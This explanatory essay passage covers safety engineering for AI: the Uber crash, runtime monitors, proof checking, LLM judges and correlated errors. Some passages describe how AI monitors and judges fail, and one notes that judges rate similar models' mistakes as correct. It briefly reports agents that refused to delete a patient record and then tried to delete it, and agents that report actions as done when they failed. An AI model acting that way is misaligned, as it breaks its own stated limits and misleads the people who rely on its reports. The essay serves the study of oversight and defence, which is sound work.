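| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
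| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the system changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her steady movement across the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible.

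The system then detected an emergency but did not brake. Uber's software suppressed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over, but the system did not warn her. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

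The software was designed to brake hard after that second only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and generated a plan to slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been looking down, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Besides delaying braking, Uber had restricted how quickly the braking force could build up. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency. A rough calculation suggests that if it had started braking immediately, within both of Uber's limits, it would have reached that point at about 35 miles per hour. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have been travelling at about 23 miles per hour and arrived a quarter of a second later, giving the woman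 a little more time to get clear.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

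After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's braking on. It also removed the one-second delay, kept each object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the revised driving software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the crash.

If the simulations are right, either a better component or an active guard would probably have saved the pedestrian. Uber's changes to tracking and prediction addressed specific mistakes that the crash had revealed. Volvo's automatic braking was already in the car and did not depend on anyone knowing about those mistakes. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by turning the braking off without fully replacing its functions.

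### False alarms and late alarms

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, even though its solution was dangerous. A guard that often brakes for no reason can cause rear-end collisions, and people may switch it off. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, therefore measures both missed dangers and false alarms. "Safety gain" is the share of dangerous images that a monitor rejects, "residual hazard" is the share that it misses, and "availability cost" is the share of safe images that it rejects.

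Recent monitors for AI perception still face a severe trade-off between coverage and false alarms. *TRIM* (2026) tested monitors that use the internal activity of a 3D object detector to predict when the detector has made an error. The figures below are for the best monitor, except in the last row, which gives the range for all versions tested.

| Share of errors detected | Share of error-free cases that raise an alarm |
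|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | 92% to 95% |

An alarm that went off at random 99% of the time would also detect 99% of errors, so the monitors are only slightly better than chance at that detection rate. A car could not brake at every alarm.

Monitors for robots have similar difficulties. These robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *RESCUE* (2026) set one monitor's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the rate was 26.5% in the test. Another type of monitor had a rate of only 2.3%.

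In more than half of the cases where the researchers could check the timing, each monitor also raised its alarm after the robot had lost its chance to recover. This doesn't necessarily mean the monitors were slow. For one group of robots, the chance to recover often disappeared so early in the task that an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

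Monitors can improve by continuing to learn after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested one that does this. On a set of simulated tasks, it gave an early warning in 48% of failed attempts, compared with 39% for a monitor that had stopped learning. "Early" meant before the shortest time in which the robot could complete the task, so some warnings may have come too late to help. False alarms occurred in 8% to 9% of successful attempts across the main tests, but in 19% to 37% under "compound drift", the hardest changes in conditions.

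Even an 8% false-alarm rate is high when failures are rare. If a robot fails once in 1,000 tasks, the monitor raises about 80 false alarms for every failure, whether or not it detects that failure. Factory staff might accept this if each alarm only made the robot pause briefly, but not if each one stopped the production line.

### Layers that reduce emergencies

In nuclear power stations, a control system runs the plant efficiently. If conditions start to leave the safe range, a limitation system intervenes while keeping the plant in operation. If safety limits are crossed, a separate shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest safety target, but the limitation system reduces how often the plant has to shut down, which is disruptive and expensive.

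Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, apply this idea to a self-driving car. Suppose the main AI classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency guard that detects only that something is in the way will brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own AI could detect the unidentified object earlier and change lanes as a precaution.

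The middle layer can be useful without being highly reliable. If it handles 90% of the situations that would otherwise trigger emergency braking, it cuts hard stops, and any rear-end collisions they cause, by a factor of ten. It can make mistakes too, but an unnecessary lane change usually does less harm than an unnecessary emergency stop. The emergency guard still has to handle the cases the middle layer misses.

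The guard can also intervene more smoothly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a flight test in which an F-16 pilot flew towards a geofence. The guard gradually took more control as the aircraft approached and turned it parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden area, and the guard reduced these commands enough to keep the aircraft out.

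A car could also use a different guard for each situation. Radar and emergency braking may suit slow traffic, while a guard for highway driving needs to look further ahead and can often just reduce speed. Another component must then identify the situation and select the right guard, and it must do so reliably.

### When there is no safe state

A guard can detect every error and still protect no one if it has no safe action to take. Stopping is often a good choice for a car, depending on where it stops. Arizona's rules for driverless vehicles gave a complete stop as an example of a low-risk state, but San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency responders.

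An aircraft with passengers can't just cut its engines in flight, so its recovery function has to keep it flying and find somewhere to land. This makes the guard more complex and harder to check than one that only switches off a drone's motors. Even after a nuclear reactor shuts down automatically, operators may need to keep intervening, as the Fukushima accident showed.

The hospital assistant has the same problem, because blocking an answer can delay treatment. A check that finds an excessive dose could send the case to a pharmacist, who would choose the right dose. If no pharmacist was available and the patient needed the drug urgently, blocking the dose would prevent an overdose but leave the patient untreated.

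## Checking what a language model writes

A geofence guard only has to compare an aircraft's position with a boundary. A written answer can be wrong in many more ways, and a check can catch only the errors revealed by what it compares the answer with. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that a system built mainly on a language model cannot be dependable without external checks. Ordinary software can do some of this checking, but they expect much of it to need more AI.

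### Proofs that a machine can check

The most complete checks are for mathematical proofs. In the programming language Lean, people and AI models can write a theorem's statement and its proof as code. The proof derives the statement step by step from axioms and earlier results. As Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, every proof has to pass Lean's kernel, a small trusted program. The kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

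This makes the model's reliability much less important. Suppose a model produces a valid proof about once in 100 attempts. The proof that passes the check is as trustworthy as one from a model that succeeds every time. A model that hallucinated less would save computing time without making the accepted theorems more reliable.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

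OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. By itself, this is weak evidence that the code helps, because all three withdrawals stem from one mistake, which had a 55% chance of occurring in the papers without code even if the code made no difference. The better reason to trust the checked results is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

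### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it, so the failed proof would reveal the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. If the code covered only positive numbers and exponents divisible by four, a case Fermat proved himself, Lean would accept a fairly easy proof, and a careless reader might think the whole theorem had been proved.

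An expert can usually spot such a mistake by reading the statement, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considered the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement was right, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

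The code can also prove less than the paper does. Of about 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result.

In December 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. The proof checker Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough for a disproof. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the six papers on the disproof also include the claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the proof of a single one doesn't establish.

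Even when the statement is right, the proof that Lean accepts may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found this mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. A correctly stated theorem still holds, since Lean has accepted a proof of it, but the mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written version. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, so a faithful translation of a whole paper is much harder to guarantee than a proof of one theorem.

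### Errors in the checker

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. The proof also passed a separate checker, nanoda, because the version used was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says the developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the bug (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

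The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity had helped find further bugs in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

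According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also proved that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming the underlying set theory is consistent. The proof doesn't cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program, so the developers made a second version in another programming language. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

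### Software that provably doesn't crash

Proof checkers also work for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Developers usually look for crashes with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. These tests can reveal a bug, but they can't rule out bugs on untested inputs.

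The project turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the programs fail. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A proof checker verifies them, so nobody has to read them. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

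Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 test programs in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They rule out crashes and memory errors but not wrong results. A dose calculator could have such a proof and still treat a weight in pounds as kilograms, giving 2.2 times the correct dose.

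To prove that a program gives the right result, engineers first have to define that result. The zlib compression method has a published standard, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version follows it. Most programs have no such document. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Their employer sells formal verification, but the English reactor supports their point, because a proof that its computer followed the programmers' instructions would have succeeded.

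### Rules for facts

Most of what language models write has no formal proof, but ordinary software can check parts of it against a record or a fixed limit.

| Check | What goes in | What the software compares it with | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation lookup | Name and reference of a case | Legal database | A real case that doesn't support the claim |
| Dose limit | Drug, dose and perhaps the patient's weight | Safe range | A normal dose that is wrong for this patient |
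| Permission check | Action an agent requests | List of permitted actions | A permitted action on the wrong record |
| Confirmation | Action an agent reports as done | Records of the system it acted on | A completed action that was a mistake |

A citation lookup would catch invented cases like those some lawyers have filed in court. If it also looked up later rulings, it could catch the overruled abortion standard that a legal research tool presented as current law. It could not check whether the model describes a valid case accurately.

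*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, a design that combines several checks. The researchers work for FlowX.AI, which builds AI systems for businesses, and they argue that "zero hallucination" should describe the system instead of the model. In HALO, the model answers from approved documents and works through fixed steps. Software checks the output against the sources, and the system declines to answer if the support is too weak. The system also logs every step and monitors quality over time.

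In one example, a model reads an invoice and reports a total of €1,234.56. The software awards 0.30 points if that number appears in the document, 0.40 if it stands beside a label such as "Total Due", 0.15 for a valid format and 0.15 for a plausible amount. The correct total scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits and reports €1,243.56, the score falls to 0.30.

By the same arithmetic, a subtotal reported as the total would score 0.60, because the number is genuine but has the wrong label. If the invoice showed the wrong total, copying it would score 1.00. The software might still catch that mistake, because it also checks whether the items add up to the total.

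HALO's most impressive figures come from a hypothetical insurer, whose hallucination rate falls from 28% to 8%. Răduță and colleagues actually tested only two parts of the design, a simplified version of the rule-based matching and a judge that is itself a language model. They used 2,700 answers that older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, had written from supplied material. Human annotators had marked statements that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. The published rates for the rule-based check correspond to roughly these numbers:

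| | Answers with a hallucination | Answers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 793 | 1,118 |
| Passed | 149 | 640 |
| Total | 942 | 1,758 |

The check caught 84% of the answers with a hallucination but also flagged 64% of the answers without one. It flagged 71% of all the answers, so flagging the same number at random would have caught 71% of the hallucinations. Of the answers that passed, 19% still contained a hallucination, down from 35% before the check.

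When a model writes text from a structured record, flagging every answer would have worked almost as well as the check did. Răduță and colleagues consider the check strong on this task because it caught 95% of the hallucinations, but their figures imply that it flagged about 94% of all the answers and that about 64% of the answers contained a hallucination. They set one threshold for all three kinds of task, and a separate threshold for structured records might do better.

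### Rules for actions

When a model can act, software can check each tool call before it runs. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes rules for this. Some actions are always forbidden, such as deleting a company's live database. Whether others are allowed depends on what the user asked for and what the agent has already done. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email, but emailing an outside address straight after reading the records could leak them. Deleting records is normally blocked, but it makes sense if the user asked the agent to clear test data. If the context is unclear, the software should hold the action until it has more information or a person decides.

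A fixed list can enforce an outright ban, but deciding whether a deletion matches the user's request requires interpreting language, which probably takes another model. Errico sets out what such a system must do and leaves others to build it. He also points out that agents often have more access than they need, for example through a calendar tool with full administrator rights. Removing unnecessary access is simpler than judging each action, because an agent that cannot delete records won't delete them even if it misunderstands a request.

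Yu and colleagues found that their agents sometimes refused to delete a patient's record and then tried to delete it. They propose an Action-Aware Supervision Layer (AASL) between a model and its tools. It would block tool calls that contradict an earlier refusal, keep its own record of what each action had achieved, and stop an agent that was making no progress. They have not deployed the layer, but they replayed recorded failures through detection software, which flagged the unsafe call in time in every case and raised no false alarms on legitimate tasks.

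The replay reused detection code from the program that had scored the original experiments, so it was likely to recognise the same failures. The study also had only one legitimate task, which seven models attempted in two ways, so there were at most 14 legitimate runs. Even with no false alarms in 14 runs, we can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 19%.

The replay did not test AASL's record of completed actions, which would deal with a different problem. An agent that orders a blood test may report it as done even though the laboratory's computer rejected the order. Software can look for the order in the laboratory's records before accepting the report. Replies from Wei Wu's personal assistant disappeared for 13 hours. A similar check that each reply had reached the user would have revealed the fault at the first missing message.

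### Language models as judges

Simple matching rules have trouble with paraphrase. If a record reads "no known drug allergies" and a summary states "tolerates all medicines", software that compares words may not detect that the second claim is stronger. A language model can compare the meanings, so developers often use a second model to judge whether the source supports the answer.

Răduță and colleagues tried two such judges on the same 2,700 answers. They measured how often each judge gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen answer with a hallucination than to a randomly chosen answer without one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

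| Check | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Rule-based matching | 64.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 84.3% |
| Rules and Claude, averaged | 84.1% |
| Rules and GPT, averaged | 83.7% |

The judges did much better than the rules, and averaging the two scores gave slightly worse results than using a judge alone. The study doesn't report miss or false-alarm rates for the judges, since these depend on where a developer sets the threshold. For a rough estimate, suppose the risk scores of hallucinated answers and of other answers follow bell curves of equal width. A judge that ranks 84.6% of pairs correctly would then have to flag 27% of the other answers to catch 80% of the hallucinated ones, and about 44% to catch 90%.

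Even a much better judge lets errors through when it handles enough answers. Suppose a hospital's assistant writes 10,000 answers a month and 500 of them contain an unsupported statement. If the judge catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it misses 25 answers with unsupported statements. Staff also have to review 950 flagged answers, half of them wrongly flagged.

If the developers then reduced hallucination tenfold and the judge still caught 95% of unsupported answers, only two or three a month would get through. Staff would still have to review about 545 alarms, of which only 48 would be genuine. A less error-prone model therefore makes the system safer but hardly reduces the work of checking it, unless the hospital also adjusts the judge.

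Răduță and colleagues expect several layers to let fewer errors through than one, but this depends on the layers missing different errors. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Tests on answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 can't show that a judge is more reliable than a current model it monitors, because the current model's remaining mistakes may be harder to recognise.

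### Checking for what is missing

These accuracy figures cover only false or unsupported statements. The annotators marked passages in each answer, and an omission leaves no passage to mark.

A judge can check a statement by looking for support in the source, but finding an omission requires working out what the answer should have contained. Suppose a patient's record contains 500 facts and a summary uses 20 of them. Checking the summary for false statements takes 20 comparisons, while checking it for omissions means deciding whether each of the other 480 facts mattered. If the judge raises a false alarm in 1% of both kinds of check, it will average one false alarm about a statement in every five summaries, but almost five about omissions in every summary.

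Which facts matter also depends on the purpose of the summary, since a kidney problem may be crucial for choosing a drug and irrelevant to treating a broken finger. NOHARM could count omissions in medical advice only because doctors had already rated about 42 possible actions for each case. A hospital could not get such ratings for every new patient.

Proof checkers have the same limitation. Lean can accept all the code that comes with a paper even if that code leaves out the main theorem, because the kernel checks only the statements it receives.

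A check for hallucination doesn't detect omissions, since an empty answer would always pass, and it can also cause them. If software deletes every sentence that a judge flags, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of true sentences, it will delete about one in 20 correct allergy warnings.

Checklists help when staff know in advance what an answer must contain. A hospital could require every discharge letter to include an allergy field marked "none", "listed below" or "not checked". Software could then reject a letter with a blank field and compare "none" with the patient's record. The required field turns some omissions into false statements, which a simple rule can catch. A checklist covers only the items on it, so the software would still miss a dangerous drug interaction that nobody had thought to include.

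## Redundancy and errors that happen together

Redundancy means having several components do the same job, so that one can fail without harm. The components check one another, so there is no need for a separate checker that can recognise a wrong answer, or for anyone to define a right answer in advance. But this works well only if the components rarely fail at the same time, and those that do the same job often have the same weaknesses.

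### Majority voting

In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a dependable machine out of parts that sometimes give the wrong output. The basic step is to run three copies of a part and take the majority of their outputs. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p and the copies fail independently, so that one copy's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has a probability of p³. Together:

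probability of a wrong majority = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.1, this comes to 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028, so voting reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Voting reduces errors by a larger factor when the parts are more reliable. If p is 0.001, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. If p is 0.6, voting increases the error rate from 60% to about 65%.

The part that counts the votes can also fail. If it reverses the result with probability e, then

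error after the vote = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

If the voter itself is wrong 1% of the time (e = 1%), one vote reduces the 10% error rate to 3.7%. Von Neumann repeated the vote at each stage of the machine so that errors would not build up. In this example the error rate settles at about 1.03%, just above the voter's own rate. The method works only if the voter is wrong less than one time in six. Software that compares three doses can easily do better than that, so the weak point is usually the assumption that errors are independent.

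Some systems use two components, which engineers call channels. A reactor may have two protection systems that can each shut it down, so a dangerous failure requires both to fail. Other systems compare two channels and enter a safe state if they differ. Knight and Leveson describe two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If they keep disagreeing by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and the crew can land without it. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. In both cases, nobody had to work out which program was right. But if both programs make the same mistake, they agree, and the comparison doesn't detect it.

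### What shared failures cost

Some nuclear protection systems are allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000, *Software Reliability and Dependability*). If two channels each meet this target and fail independently, both will fail on the same demand at most once in 100 million demands.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If p is each channel's probability of failure on demand and s is the shared fraction, then

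probability that both fail = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

The first term is 5 in a million and the second is only about 9 in a billion, so the pair fails about 500 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. The pair is 20 times as reliable as a single channel, rather than the 10,000 times expected with independent failures.

Adding a third channel with the same shared weakness would reduce only the second term, which is already negligible. If each channel were ten times more reliable but 5% of the remaining failures were still shared, the pair would improve tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

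The shared cause can be physical, as in a crash Knight and Leveson mention, where one mode of vibration affected all three parts of an aircraft's triply redundant system. Two identical valves usually wear out at different times, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program that has failed on a particular input will always fail on it until somebody removes the fault. Three identical copies would all give the same wrong answer, so voting would not catch the error. Protection against software faults therefore requires diversity, or building the channels differently so that they are less likely to fail on the same cases.

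### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The obvious way to get diversity is to have separate teams each write their own version of a program, which engineers call N-version programming. Its early supporters assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine.

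Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The decision depends on 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

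The programs were individually reliable. Of the million tests, 23 programs passed more than 99.9%, including six that never failed, and the worst failed 9,656. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 127 tests with multiple failures, a tenfold difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

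About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one case, the program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. Some students checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a poor understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all affected programs from both universities, so using two universities didn't prevent such coincidences.

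The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson conclude that engineers can't calculate a system's reliability by multiplying the failure rates of its versions, but they don't conclude that redundancy is useless.

Engineers also cannot easily show that a particular set of versions fails independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical systems need. To confirm that two channels fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to watch the pair for billions of hours. They had hoped to avoid such long testing by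 multiplying the channels' separate failure probabilities.

Forty years later, AI has made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

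Most of the coincidences came from one mistake. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That circle can be larger than the smallest one that contains them, and it can be enormous if the points lie almost on a line. Programs in all three languages made this mistake, so changing the language added little diversity.

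Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer in each. On average, a single program failed on 387 tests and a group of three failed on 131. The improvement would have been much larger if the programs had failed independently, but nearly 12,000 of the groups did not fail on any test.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

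In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical explanation of why versions of a program fail together even when their programmers never communicate. Their idea was that some demands are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby (2009) explain in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that if one program fails on a random demand, that demand is probably a difficult one, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

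For example, suppose 1% of demands are hard, and a typical program fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Its overall failure rate is then one in 1,000. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together once in a million demands. Instead, they fail together on 1% of the hard demands, or one demand in 10,000. Joint failures are therefore 100 times as common as they would be under independence, even though neither program was copied from the other.

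In general, if θ is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given demand, then

probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between demands. It is zero only if all demands are equally hard, so in this model independently written versions never fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, and they almost always do so more often.

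Littlewood and Miller answered in 1989 that the channels need not come from the same process. If engineers deliberately use two different methods, A and B, each has its own pattern of difficulty:

probability that both fail = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + (covariance of θA and θB)

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods, but it can also be negative. In the example, if the second method had trouble with a completely different 1% of demands, the two programs would never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If the methods shared half of their hard demands, the programs would fail together once in 20,000 demands, 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

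Nuclear engineers seek this kind of diversity by basing protection channels on different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Airbus has used diverse software in its flight controls, and Littlewood and Rushby note that by 2009 the software had been in service for a very long time, apparently without a critical failure. That record is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how much of the success came from diversity and how much from careful development.

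Some situations are hard for almost any method of perception. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

A second perception system might well have failed too, because a person underneath a car is largely out of view of its cameras and lidar, and such scenes must be very rare in anyone's training data. A human driver would probably have stayed put after seeing her fall in front of the car and feeling the impact. This suggests a different kind of safeguard, a rule that the car stays still after any collision until a person has checked the scene. The rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a minor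 bump, but it needs only a reliable way to detect an impact and does not depend on recognising a person under the car.

### A channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software had no faults. Its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is much simpler and uses no software, so one could reasonably argue that its design might be perfect, meaning that it would never fail because of a design fault.

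Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Either can shut the reactor down.

1. If A works, the system is safe. If B is perfect, the system is also safe. A dangerous failure therefore requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. It doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one.

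The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

probability that the system fails ≤ (probability that A fails) × (probability that B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying A's failure rate by B's failure rate would be wrong, because a demand that makes A fail may also be hard for B.

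Nobody knows either probability exactly, and doubts about the two may be linked. If the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, both channels could be wrong. If there is a chance c that such a misunderstanding makes both useless, the limit rises to roughly c plus the product of the two probabilities. In the example, a c of one in 100,000 doubles the limit. A simple second channel reduces the number of common causes but doesn't eliminate them.

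With this design, if removing an error source makes the complex channel A fail a tenth as often, the limit falls tenfold, whichever errors disappear. For AI, it is difficult to find a simple channel that covers the whole danger. A geofence guard can do so when the danger is leaving a block of airspace. A program that enforces a hospital's dose limit could be faultless and still approve a normal dose of a drug the patient is allergic to. It is certainly imperfect as protection against all harmful prescriptions, so the second probability is 1 and adding the program does not lower the limit.

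### Language models that make the same mistakes

When no simple channel exists, developers often use several language models and compare their answers. This would work well if different companies' models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using more than 350 models.

On one leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On a larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

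Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions themselves. Many models choose the same plausible wrong option, just as many programs failed on the circle problem, and a mistake in the answer key would cause good models to be marked wrong on the same question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

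Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If a judge makes the same error as the model it is checking, it will mark the wrong answer as correct.

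These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but the problem has persisted. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Any system that picks one of their answers, for example by voting, could therefore have got at most 94.8% of the problems right.

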